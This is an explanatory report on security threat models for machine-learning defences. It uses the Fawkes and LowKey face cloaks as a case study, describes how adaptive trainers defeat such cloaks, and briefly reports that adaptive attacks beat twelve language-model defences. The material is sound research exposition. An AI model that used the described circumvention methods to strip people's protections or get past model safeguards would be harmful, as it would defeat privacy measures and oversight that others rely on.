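# Whether a defence broken under one threat model still protects under another

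## Threat models, and what a successful attack does and does not show

In computer security, a defence is a measure that stops people from using a system or data in ways its owner does not want. In machine learning, the word covers very different measures. Photographers and artists can add faint changes to their pictures so that AI models misread them. Engineers train image classifiers to withstand doctored inputs, and put filters around language models to catch malicious instructions. Other researchers then test these defences by attacking them, and when an attack works, they report the defence as broken.

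Every successful attack is carried out under particular conditions. A *threat model* states those conditions: what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend, and who moves first. A *break* is a demonstration that a defence fails against at least one attacker whom a stated threat model allows. It does not show whether the defence still stops other attackers. *Residual protection* is whatever the defence still prevents, against some attackers, after a break. Critics of a broken defence tend to assume that it has no residual protection, while its makers tend to assume that it has plenty, and often neither side has measured it.

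### The parts of a threat model

Lock makers have worked with threat models for a long time. UL 437, an American standard for high-security locks, rates them by how long they resist attack. Lockwiki's *UL 437* gives ten minutes of picking and five of drilling, sawing or prying for a door lock, and lists the permitted tools, among them a handheld drill that turns at no more than 1,900 revolutions a minute. Drilling through such a lock in three minutes with a permitted drill would contradict the rating, but picking it in twenty minutes would not. A burglary through the kitchen window shows nothing about the lock either way. The American standard for cabinet locks from ANSI/BHMA (2010) contains a warning that no lock gives complete security by itself and that people may get in elsewhere on the property.

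The European standard for doors and windows, EN 1627, has six classes of burglary resistance, each assuming a different type of burglar. BFH's *Testing services for burglary resistance*, from a Swiss university laboratory that tests doors, describes these burglars. In the lowest class, the burglar kicks and shoulders the door and carries a few small tools. He does not know how strong the door is or what lies behind it, has little time, avoids noise and will take few risks. In the highest class, he brings a splitting maul and an angle grinder with a 230 mm disc. He expects a large haul, has prepared well and does not mind the noise. The descriptions cover the burglar's goal, knowledge, tools, time and appetite for risk, and the door maker has to commit to a design before any attack.

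*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine learning defences, divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An untargeted goal, such as making a classifier label a cat as anything other than a cat, is easier to achieve than a targeted one, such as making it answer "dog". Often only one kind of error matters to the attacker. A malware author, for example, gains when a detector passes a malicious program as harmless, but not when it flags a harmless one.

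The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal, so it means little without a stated way of judging success. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study of protections against AI image editing, counts an attack as successful when the edited picture follows the instruction and looks about as good as the same edit made on an unprotected original. Success rates for attacks with different goals are not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a hidden trigger planted during training and a printed patch that makes a system do its task worse. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks.

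An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the system. An *unaware attacker* does not know of the defence or makes no effort to defeat it, while an *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. An attacker with *white-box access* can see all of the system's internals, and one with *black-box access* sees only what the system returns for chosen inputs. For example, someone running an open image generator at home can inspect all its internals but may not know that the pictures going into it are protected, which would make them an unaware attacker with white-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes black-box attackers who see a model's numerical scores from those who see only its final answer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*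 (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker who cannot query the target at all.

Capabilities set the limits on what the attacker may change. Most work on image classifiers allows only changes too small to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and could not find a compelling one. Their example of a real attacker is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright detector. The stream must still show the fight, but it can have a cropped edge or a strange border because the viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate it.

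An attacker's budget also includes money and computing time, though researchers often set these aside. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence can be beaten, not how hard it is to beat. Their attacks beat twelve recent defences of language models, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The results show that these defences can be beaten, but not how well someone with one afternoon and no expertise would do against them.

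The last part of a threat model is the order of moves. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to commit first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a model on them. Spam filtering works roughly like this, in repeated rounds. A defender who commits first has to withstand every method that anyone thinks of later. The order of moves can therefore change what a break shows. Carlini and David Wagner had broken a series of methods for detecting doctored images. Gilmer and colleagues observe that these breaks showed the methods to fail as fixed defences, but left open whether they had merit as defences that somebody keeps updating. In image protection, the defender has to commit first. Zhao and colleagues describe a setting in which the owner chooses one protection, publishes the picture and loses all control over the copies.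 The attacker then picks the tools, which may be newer than the picture.

### How an image model learns, and how a small change misleads it

To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue). An image classifier is a formula that turns this list into a score for each possible label. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and training sets them. The computer runs a labelled picture through the formula and calculates the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the answer was. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and shifts them all slightly in those directions. After many such steps, the formula labels most new pictures correctly.

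Image generators learn by the same kind of step on a different task. In the dominant type, the diffusion model, the computer adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to estimate that noise so that the computer can remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text description. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, which one network (the encoder) produces and another turns back into pixels. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on a small set of new pictures, so that it learns, say, one person's face with a tiny fraction of the original computation. *Style mimicry* is fine-tuning on an artist's works so that the generator produces new images in that artist's style. The tool Glaze tries to prevent this.

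The arithmetic of training also runs in the other direction. Hold the parameters fixed, and calculate for each pixel value which change would *raise* the loss. Then shift every value a little in that direction. In symbols, for a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ and loss $L$, the search is for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where the condition under the "max" means that no single value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Gilmer and colleagues trace the interest in this effect to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who took pictures that a leading classifier labelled correctly and changed them so slightly that people typically saw no difference, while the classifier's answer changed.

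A toy model shows why such small changes are enough. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and the model's score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of equal size and mixed signs. If every value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the effects on the score cancel. If each value instead moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up and the score moves nearly 900 times as far (the square root of 786,432), yet the two pictures look equally unaltered. Real networks are not weighted sums, but for small changes to the input they behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

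In research on classifiers, the attacker makes such a change, but in image protection the image's owner does. A *protective perturbation*, or cloak, is a set of small changes to an image's pixels meant to make AI models misread or mislearn it. "Defender" here always means the person protecting the images and "attacker" the person who wants to use them, even where a paper's terms are the other way round.

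The defender needs a model to compute $\delta$ but does not know which model the attacker will use. So the defender computes it on a stand-in, called a *surrogate model*, and hopes that the perturbation also works on the attacker's model. The attacker may also process the protected image first to remove the perturbation. This is called *purification*, and it ranges from ordinary JPEG compression to having another AI model redraw the picture. Zhao and colleagues write the whole chain as $\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{P}(x+\delta), y)$, where the defender controls only $\delta$, and the attacker controls the purification step $\mathcal{P}$, the editing program $\mathcal{E}$ and the editing instruction, which $y$ now stands for.

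They test three levels of attacker: one whose editor matches the surrogate, one whose editor differs from it, and one who processes the picture before editing. They also point out that the "attacker" need not be trying to defeat the protection. An ordinary user's editing program may happen to use a different model from the defender's surrogate, and its routine processing may weaken the protection.

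### What one attack proves

Take the set of attackers that a threat model allows. For each attacker $a$ in it, write $r_0(a)$ for the success rate without the defence and $r(a)$ for the rate with it. Three claims about the defence then look like this:

- It is secure if $r(a)$ is zero, or below some agreed small number, for *every* attacker in the set.
- It is broken if $r(a)$ is above that number for *some* attacker in the set.
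- It is useless if $r(a) = r_0(a)$ for *every* attacker in the set.

A defence is broken if it is not secure, so one working attack is enough to show that it is broken, however many others fail. Calling a defence useless is, like calling it secure, a claim about every relevant attacker, because each of them must do as well as if the defence were not there. A single attack cannot show that, except in the unusual case where only one attacker matters.

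Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, since success means that no attack works, and this makes it very hard to test for. Their example is a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. A determined attacker does not choose inputs at random, so evaluators search for the worst case, and surviving only weak searches is little evidence that a defence works. The alternative to searching is a *certificate*, a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated bound can change a model's output, which guarantees nothing about attacks outside that bound.

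The difference $r_0(a) - r(a)$ measures the residual protection against a particular attacker, and it can be well above zero even for the attacker who broke the defence. Suppose an attacker who would always succeed without the defence succeeds 60% of the time with it. This is a break under most threat models, but the defence still stops four in ten of that attacker's attempts.

A defence that helps under one threat model can also do harm under another. Gilmer and colleagues describe the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against tiny perturbations raise a classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack more likely to succeed than it would be with no defence.

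Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker who may do anything can alter the model's parameters directly, and no defence of the kind discussed here survives that. If the defender has never said what the attacker may do, any successful attack can be dismissed afterwards as outside what the defender had in mind. They therefore hold that an attack outside the stated threat model is not a break, because the defender never claimed to stop it. Such an attack can still be important and useful research, since it may show that the defence has little practical value.

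### Which results carry over to other attackers

Suppose attacker B can do everything attacker A can, and both have the same goal. Any attack that works for A then also works for B, so if A can break a defence, B can too, and if B cannot, neither can A. The reverse inferences fail because B may be able to break a defence that A cannot. Carlini and colleagues apply this to access when they write that robustness under white-box testing implies robustness against black-box attackers, "but not the other way around".

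Gilmer and colleagues use the same ordering to check published results. Some papers report that their defence does better against a strictly more powerful attacker, for instance one with white-box instead of black-box access. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion. The stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one, so the two results cannot both reflect what the attackers could do. Probably the stronger attack got stuck and the evaluators stopped too soon.

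Gilmer and colleagues also give a clear example of security under a narrow threat model failing to carry over to a broader one. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had built a classifier of handwritten digits that withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that the digit stay legible. When they altered background pixels without restriction, the classifier got nothing right. When they drew a single line across the picture at a random angle, the classifier made a mistake after a median of six tries, and this attack required no knowledge of the model. An attacker limited only by legibility can make the small changes and many others. The result for small changes still stood, but it had never covered larger changes such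 as a drawn line.

A break by the *weakest* attacker is the most damaging, because practically everyone else could do the same. If ordinary users with ordinary software get past a protection without noticing that it exists, it stops almost no one. A break by an expert with white-box access and a week of computing shows only that the protection fails against people at least as well equipped.

For many pairs of attackers, neither is strictly stronger than the other. The United States government buys two classes of filing cabinet for secret papers. According to DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, both resist 20 man-hours of surreptitious entry (which leaves no trace) and 30 man-minutes of covert entry (which only an inspection would reveal). Class 5 also resists ten man-minutes of forced entry, while Class 6 has no forced-entry requirement. DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA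 approved Security Containers* lists a weapons cabinet, Class 5-W, that is rated only for ten minutes of forced entry. A thief with a crowbar can leave traces but has no patience, while a spy has all weekend but must leave no sign, so neither has all the other's options. If the thief wrenches open a Class 6 cabinet in two minutes, that is no evidence about the spy, and the cabinet may still do its intended job as well as before.

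Two threat models for a classifier can also each permit changes that the other excludes. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence that claims to stop changes of up to 1.5 in the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and a critic who beats it with changes below 0.1 in the $L_\infty$ norm (the largest change to any one value). Although 0.1 is the smaller number, the critic's changes can exceed the defender's limit. On a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, moving every pixel by just under 0.1 gives an $L_2$ norm of nearly 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a change of 1 in either norm, which is within the defender's limit but ten times the critic's.

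Carlini and colleagues think it is safe in practice to make one inference of this kind, that a system that fails against tiny perturbations will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers too. This must be right as far as the size of the change goes, since anyone free to make large changes can also make small ones. But the standard tests also give the attacker the model's parameters and direct control of every pixel, and a real attacker may have neither. Such an attacker can make larger changes but has less knowledge and less control, so a system's result against one kind of attacker doesn't guarantee the same result against the other.

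An ordering of threat models also holds only at a given time. Once someone releases an expert's method as a free program, people who could never have devised it can use it to break the same defence.

### Why researchers test against attackers who know everything

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who set out six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that the system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, which the two correspondents can change whenever they like, has to stay secret. This is *Kerckhoffs's principle*. Too many people handle a cipher machine for its design to stay secret, and replacing every machine once the design is out is slow and expensive, while replacing a key is easy.

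Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at every use meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. Cloaks meet these conditions poorly. Anyone can download a public cloaking program, run it on their own pictures and study what it does, so its method is not secret. A user also cannot replace the cloak on a published picture, because other people have already saved copies.

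Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. They say that withstanding such attackers is a bare minimum and in no way suggests that a defence will withstand others. Carlini and Wagner once tested defences against unaware attackers, but only to show that some failed even then. Carlini and colleagues report that the two now regret not making this purpose explicit, and discourage citing the work in support of such tests.

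This is correct as a point about inference, because unaware attackers are the weakest and security against weaker attackers does not imply security against stronger ones. As advice about what to measure, it fits some defences better than others. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume that attackers know how the defence works, but many of the people who misuse a cloaked holiday photograph may be using whatever editing program came with their phone. If most misuse comes from people like that, the photograph's owner would most want to know how often they succeed with and without the cloak. A test on them supports a claim only about them, and only until they hear about the countermeasures.

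### Two opposite mistakes

Many defences that can be broken still provide useful security. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of statistical malware detectors. The makers of these detectors know that they err, and assume that a motivated attacker can fool them. They still deploy them against known families of malware from unsophisticated authors with little economic reason to work around them, or use them to sort suspicious files for human experts. Similarly, D. Sculley and colleagues built a spam filter to cope with deliberately misspelt words. It still made errors in the worst case, and years later nobody had a perfect filter, but Gilmer and colleagues count it among the best work in the field because it addressed an attack that spammers were really using at the time.

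The opposite mistake is to assume that a defence broken by an expert still works against everyone else because nobody has shown otherwise. The lack of a known attack may only mean that nobody competent has tried one. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 classifier defences that three follow-up papers found to be less robust than first reported. Nasr and colleagues beat twelve language-model defences, most of which had looked close to perfect in their makers' own tests.

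In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) explains why this second mistake is so hard to correct. Observing a bad outcome can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the bad outcome may still come. So nobody can refute a claim of the form "without measure X you are not secure", since that would require observing that a system without X is secure. Herley mentions having used a six-character lower-case password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but a believer in long passwords can always reply that the incident has not happened yet. A newly discovered or merely imagined attack can thus be a reason to add a measure to the list of things people ought to do, but no possible evidence can be a reason to remove it.

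Weaker claims, such as the claim that X *improves* security, have the same problem. The natural test compares people who use X with people who do not. If the users fare better, the claim is established. If both groups fare the same, believers in X have several replies, and Herley grants that each can be legitimate. X may be like a lifeboat, which makes no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a study would have to follow millions of people for years to show a difference. But if better outcomes confirm the claim and equal outcomes never count against it, it is not a claim about outcomes.

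Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that equal outcomes with and without it under those conditions refute the claim that it helps. The conditions must be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because one can always say that the attackers so far lacked motivation. "It still deters casual misuse" is also too vague, because anyone who gets through can be reclassified as not casual.

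A testable version of the claim would name the people, the tools and the outcome. An example would be that, among people who fine-tune a particular generator with its default settings on twenty pictures by one artist, those with protected pictures get a recognisable imitation less than half as often as those with unprotected ones. This may well be false, and an experiment could show that it is.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as theories and even theorems do. On this view, a break should change the claim people make for a defence. After a counterexample, for instance, "this cloak stops AI models from learning your style" becomes "this cloak stops people who use these tools and do not purify the picture first". The narrower claim may be true, but it is a new claim,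 and the failure of the old one is not evidence for it.

### Counting the attackers

Both the protection a broken defence still gives and the accuracy worth giving up for it depend on who the attackers are. Say a defence lowers a classifier's accuracy by $c$ percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by $g$ points on attacked ones. If a share $p$ of all inputs comes from attackers, the defence raises overall accuracy when $pg > (1-p)c$, that is, when $p > c/(c+g)$. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a worked case from Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow. To prefer one particular defended classifier to an undefended one, its owner would have to believe that attackers of the specified kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. A second defended classifier withstood attacks better than the undefended one but was not the best choice at any share.

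The same calculation works for attackers of different skill. In an invented example, 100 people want to misuse an artist's pictures, all of whom would succeed without a defence and do equal harm. The defence stops 90% of the 80 who use default tools, 20% of the 15 who know some simple countermeasures, and none of the five experts. Then somebody releases an easy-to-use removal tool, and many of the 80 start using simple countermeasures instead.

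| Group | Share stopped | People before | Succeed before | People after | Succeed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default tools | 90% | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Simple countermeasures | 20% | 15 | 12 | 75 | 60 |
| Experts | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All | | 100 | 25 | 100 | 67 |

The defence prevents 75% of the harm before the release and 33% afterwards. It stops the same share of each group in both halves of the table, so the drop comes entirely from the change in the population of attackers. An evaluator who tests against experts would have reported 0% protection both times, and one who tests against default tools would have reported 90% both times. Both results would be correct for the attackers tested, but neither would have shown the artist that more than half of the protection had gone.

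The example makes two assumptions that favour the defence. The first is that the new tool works no better than the old simple countermeasures. If the tool instead gives everyone the experts' method, all 75 people in the middle group succeed, and the total rises to 82. The second is that every attacker does equal harm. Suppose instead that each expert does as much harm as 20 of the others, perhaps by running a commercial service. Harm without the defence then comes to 195 units. With the original mix of attackers, the defence still prevents 75 units, but that is now 38% of the harm instead of 75%.

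Not everyone who could switch to a removal tool will. Herley remarks that attackers can seldom adapt for free, and even a free program takes some trouble to find and learn. How many people will bother is an empirical question about those people, which testing the defence alone cannot answer.

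## Fawkes and LowKey: photo cloaks against face recognition

In July 2020, computer scientists at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free program that cloaks a person's photos before they go online. People had downloaded it more than 840,000 times by May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). Its makers had in mind companies like Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion photos from the web and trained a face recogniser on them without asking anyone. In January 2021 a second group, mostly at the University of Maryland, published a rival cloak, LowKey. By the end of 2021, a third group had broken both and argued that no later version could repair the damage.

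### How Fawkes moves a face

A face recogniser first finds the face in a photo and aligns it, turning and scaling it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A network called a *feature extractor* then converts the face into a list of numbers, its feature vector. The extractor is trained on very many labelled faces to give similar vectors for photos of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. The operator keeps a *gallery* of photos with known names. For a new photo, such as one from a street camera, the recogniser returns the name on the gallery photo with the nearest vector. Some operators instead train a small classifier on the extractor's vectors, with one label per person.

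People can't alter what a street camera records, but they can alter the photos that end up in the gallery. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe how to do it. Suppose Alice wants to protect her photos. The program takes some candidate people from a public dataset and picks the one whose average feature vector is least like Alice's. Call him Tom. For each photo $x$ of Alice it takes a photo $x_T$ of Tom and searches for the cloak $\delta$ that solves

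$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\ \Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<\rho,$$

where $\Phi$ is the surrogate extractor on Alice's computer and $\rho$ caps how different the photo may look to a person. The cloaked photo still looks like Alice to her friends, but its vector is close to Tom's. A collector who trains on it attaches Alice's name to Tom's region of the feature space. When a camera then photographs her real face, the vector lands where Alice truly belongs. None of her gallery photos are there, so the recogniser names whoever is nearest.

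The cloak can work without Tom in the gallery, but only if someone there is nearer to the real Alice than her own cloaked photos are. Fawkes protected its user in 68% of tests when the recogniser held only two people, and in over 99% when it held more than six.

The cloak also has to work on extractors other than Alice's. At first, it often moved the vector much less on a different extractor. Shan and colleagues improved this by training the surrogate further on doctored photos until it stopped reacting to weak perturbations. Cloaks that fooled the retrained surrogate worked better on other extractors, and protection was at least 95% for every pair of extractors they tried.

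The Fawkes paper tested its cloaks on three commercial services, using 82 photos of one co-author. Fifty were cloaked and uploaded under that person's name, and the other 32 were used as new photos. With the ordinary cloak, Microsoft's service failed to recognise the co-author in all of the new photos, Amazon's in 34% of them, and Face++, a Chinese service, in none. With the hardened cloak, all three services failed on all 32. Blurring the cloaked photos or adding noise did not restore recognition. An extractor hardened much more than Alice's reduced protection to 64%, but a more visible cloak restored it to 100%.

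Shan and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof, because a later workaround would expose photos that people had already published. SciTechDaily reported a stronger claim from the researchers, that cloaked photos could eventually leave future models unable to recognise a person at all. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's developers, told UChicago CS that he expected countermeasures in the short term but a significant role for such tools in the long run.

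### LowKey and its criticisms of Fawkes

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, do without Tom. Their program pushes the photo's vector away from the original in any direction that works, and it does so on four extractors at once. Leaving out some scaling, it looks for the altered photo $x'$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big(\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\|^2+\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\|^2\Big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x').$$

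Here $f_i$ is an extractor, $A$ finds and aligns the face, $G$ blurs the picture, and LPIPS measures how different the two photos look. Including $A$ means the cloak is computed on the face as a real recogniser would receive it. The blurred term favours smooth changes, which a collector cannot simply filter out.

Cherepanova and colleagues criticised the tests of Fawkes for three reasons. Shan and colleagues assumed that the operator trains on each person's photos, while the best systems keep one extractor fixed and only compare vectors. Shan and colleagues also counted only the top match, though police departments often want a list of suspects, and their gallery in the commercial tests held just 50 images. Cherepanova and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey on FaceScrub, which has over 100,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They cloaked the gallery photos of 100 celebrities, and for Amazon they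 also added photos of strangers to the gallery. The table gives the share of new photos that each service recognised.

| Service | Uncloaked gallery | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, top match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, top match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did worse here, which is odd because a fuller gallery should have helped it. This may be partly because the two groups counted success differently. Amazon's service reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. A cloak can push Alice's similarity score below that threshold while her own photos remain the nearest in the gallery. Shan and colleagues would count that as protection, but it would be a failure in a test that ranks the gallery by similarity.

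Fawkes still prevented about one recognition in six when only Amazon's top match counted, although Cherepanova and colleagues call it ineffective. It gave some protection against a system that acts automatically on one name, but practically none against a detective who reads through 50 candidates.

The result on Microsoft's service did not last either. In January 2021, two students cloaked 70 photos of one of them and trained the service on these and on photos of 40 other people (Janssen and Carton, *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, 2021). The service recognised all 31 test photos at every cloaking strength, though at the highest strength its average confidence fell from 96.6% to 79.3%. According to BGR, the makers of Fawkes reported signs in early 2021 that Microsoft had trained its service against their cloaks, and updated the program.

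### Three kinds of model trainer

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested the original Fawkes (version 0.3), its April 2021 update (version 1.0) and LowKey. They call the photo owner the attacker, because cloaking corrupts training data, and the recogniser's trainer the defender. In this report, the photo owner is the defender and the trainer is the attacker.

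Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also used FaceScrub, which has over 50,000 photos. In each run, they put 70% of one celebrity's photos in the gallery, cloaked at the tool's strongest setting, and left the other 529 people's photos uncloaked. They then tested whether the recogniser identified the celebrity in the remaining 30%, all uncloaked, by matching each photo to the nearest one in the gallery. They repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates, with a high error rate meaning good protection.

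The cloaks worked well against the baseline trainer, who takes an existing extractor and does nothing to counter them. With the WebFace extractor, the recogniser got 55% to 77% of the cloaked users' photos wrong, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people without cloaks.

The "oblivious" trainer does not know about cloaks, but waits for a better extractor and runs the old photos through it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues simulated this trainer with seven extractors, from FaceNet (2015) to two from 2021. Fawkes 0.3 had a substantial effect only on WebFace, its own surrogate. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its new surrogate, Celeb1M, and also worked on FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace, but it failed on MagFace, released in March 2021. LowKey worked on MagFace too, and failed only on a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model.

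The adaptive trainer knows about the cloaks and can run the public tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used the programs, without looking inside them, to cloak photos of up to 265 other FaceScrub celebrities. They then trained WebFace to give each person's cloaked and original photos the same name. Cloaked users were then no safer than anyone else. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the study, reports an error rate of 5% to 8% for both cloaked and uncloaked people.

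An adaptive trainer can also detect and discard cloaked photos. A small network trained on photos of 25 people caught 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 others, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. Discarding them helps the trainer only if uncloaked photos of the same person exist. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that detection may itself be harmful, for instance if the police take an interest in people who try to hide.

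A recogniser can resist cloaks without becoming less accurate for people who don't use them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used the resistant model only when MagFace's confidence was low, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary photos. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

### One cloak against every later recogniser

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that such cloaks can never protect privacy, because the photo's owner has to choose a cloak first, while a collector who has saved the photo can choose a recogniser years later.

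The ordering of attackers applies to dates as well. Write $M_t$ for the recognisers and training methods that exist at date $t$, and $r_m$ for the share of new photos of Alice that method $m$ recognises when her gallery photos carry a given cloak. The best-equipped collector then succeeds at the rate

$$r(t)=\max_{m\in M_t} r_m .$$

People keep adding methods to $M_t$ and rarely lose one, so $r(t)$ does not fall. A collector in 2026 can do whatever a collector in 2021 could, so a cloak that has been broken stays broken. A cloak that survives every test today may still fail next month. The threat model for a published photo therefore needs an end date, as does a claim such as "Fawkes protects Alice".

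Updating the tool helps only photos that are not yet online. In one run, a user cloaked half of the gallery photos with Fawkes 0.3 and the other half with 1.0. Celeb1M, which version 1.0 fools completely, got only 6% of that person's new photos wrong, because it could match them to the older half. A collector who has found a way past an old cloak can ignore photos the user posts later. This works as long as the face stays recognisable, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that photos of someone at 20 still identify them at 30. Updates to Glaze, a cloak for artists' work, also come too late for pictures already published, and newer models have removed protections against AI editing in the same way. Someone who fools a camera with patterned glasses has the advantage instead, because the wearer acts last and can change the pattern.

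The argument from the order of moves is sound, but the face experiments support it less well than they seem to. MagFace was a month older than the version of Fawkes that failed on it, and Fawkes 0.3 failed on extractors that were years old when it came out. These results show that the cloaks carried over badly to other extractors, whatever their date. The CLIP recogniser has a different problem. Fine-tuned on faces in the usual way, it was over 95% accurate but lost most of its resistance to cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues restored the resistance by averaging its parameters with those of the original CLIP, a method other researchers had only recently published. This lowered its accuracy to 92%, and a trainer who knew nothing of cloaks would have had little reason to accept that loss. Even then, LowKey raised the recogniser's error rate to 16%, about twice its normal rate.

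Their best evidence that perturbations weaken against newer models comes from pictures of ordinary objects. They altered pictures to fool four image classifiers that were current in 2015, then tested them on models from later years. A model from December 2015 labelled 8% of the altered pictures correctly. One from October 2020 labelled 57% correctly, against 83% for clean pictures, so the perturbations still had some effect after five years. The trend was uneven, and one 2019 model labelled only 26% correctly.

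### What a temporary cloak is good for

A cloak is unreliable for lasting anonymity, but one that delays recognition could be enough for someone who only wants to stop strangers from looking them up for the next few months. However, that person couldn't tell when the delay had ended, or whether the cloak had ever worked, because collectors don't let the public query their private recognisers.

Trusting a cloak may also change what a person posts. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about people who would otherwise have kept their photos offline. For them, posting a photo with even a fairly good cloak is riskier than posting nothing. People who would have posted anyway benefit from any protection the cloak still gives.

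Photo cloaks are more likely to keep working against a recogniser that nobody updates. If a shop installs Celeb1M and never replaces it, photos cloaked with Fawkes 1.0 should fool it as well in ten years as on the first day. But Alice would have to know which extractor the shop uses and hope that the shop never upgrades it.

Old cloaks can also keep working after a collector switches to a new extractor, if the collector has thrown the photos away. Vectors from different extractors are not comparable, so the collector has to recompute the whole gallery from the photos and cannot do this directly from the old vectors. However, the collector may be able to rebuild the faces from those vectors. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with Fawkes-cloaked photos, and a different recogniser still accepted the rebuilt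 faces at a high rate. If a photo is still online, the collector can also download it again.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think only legislation can solve the problem. The ICLR Blogposts article agrees that law is the better long-run answer, but argues that it is slow and differs between countries, so a temporary technical measure would still be useful. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody presents the temporary measure as permanent.

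### The photos that are already online

Even a cloak that fooled every future recogniser would fail for most adults, because uncloaked photos of them are already on the web. Shan and colleagues found that protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's photos in the training set were uncloaked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked photo could defeat the cloaks, because a nearest-match recogniser looks for the closest gallery photo. It can identify Alice from one good uncloaked picture, even if the gallery also contains her fifty cloaked ones.

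As a remedy, Shan and colleagues proposed that Alice open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures of someone else, cloaked so that their vectors resemble those of her real face. The recogniser then has another name it could give to her real face. When Alice knew the collector's extractor, this decoy kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of her photos were uncloaked. Average protection was above 65% when she had to prepare for four possible extractors.

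A collector can avoid both the decoys and the cloaks by using only photos posted before the first cloaking tools came out. This requires no new recogniser and no knowledge of how any cloak works. It fails only for people with no labelled photos from before 2020, such as someone who was a small child then and whose parents posted none.

### Face cloaks in 2025 and 2026

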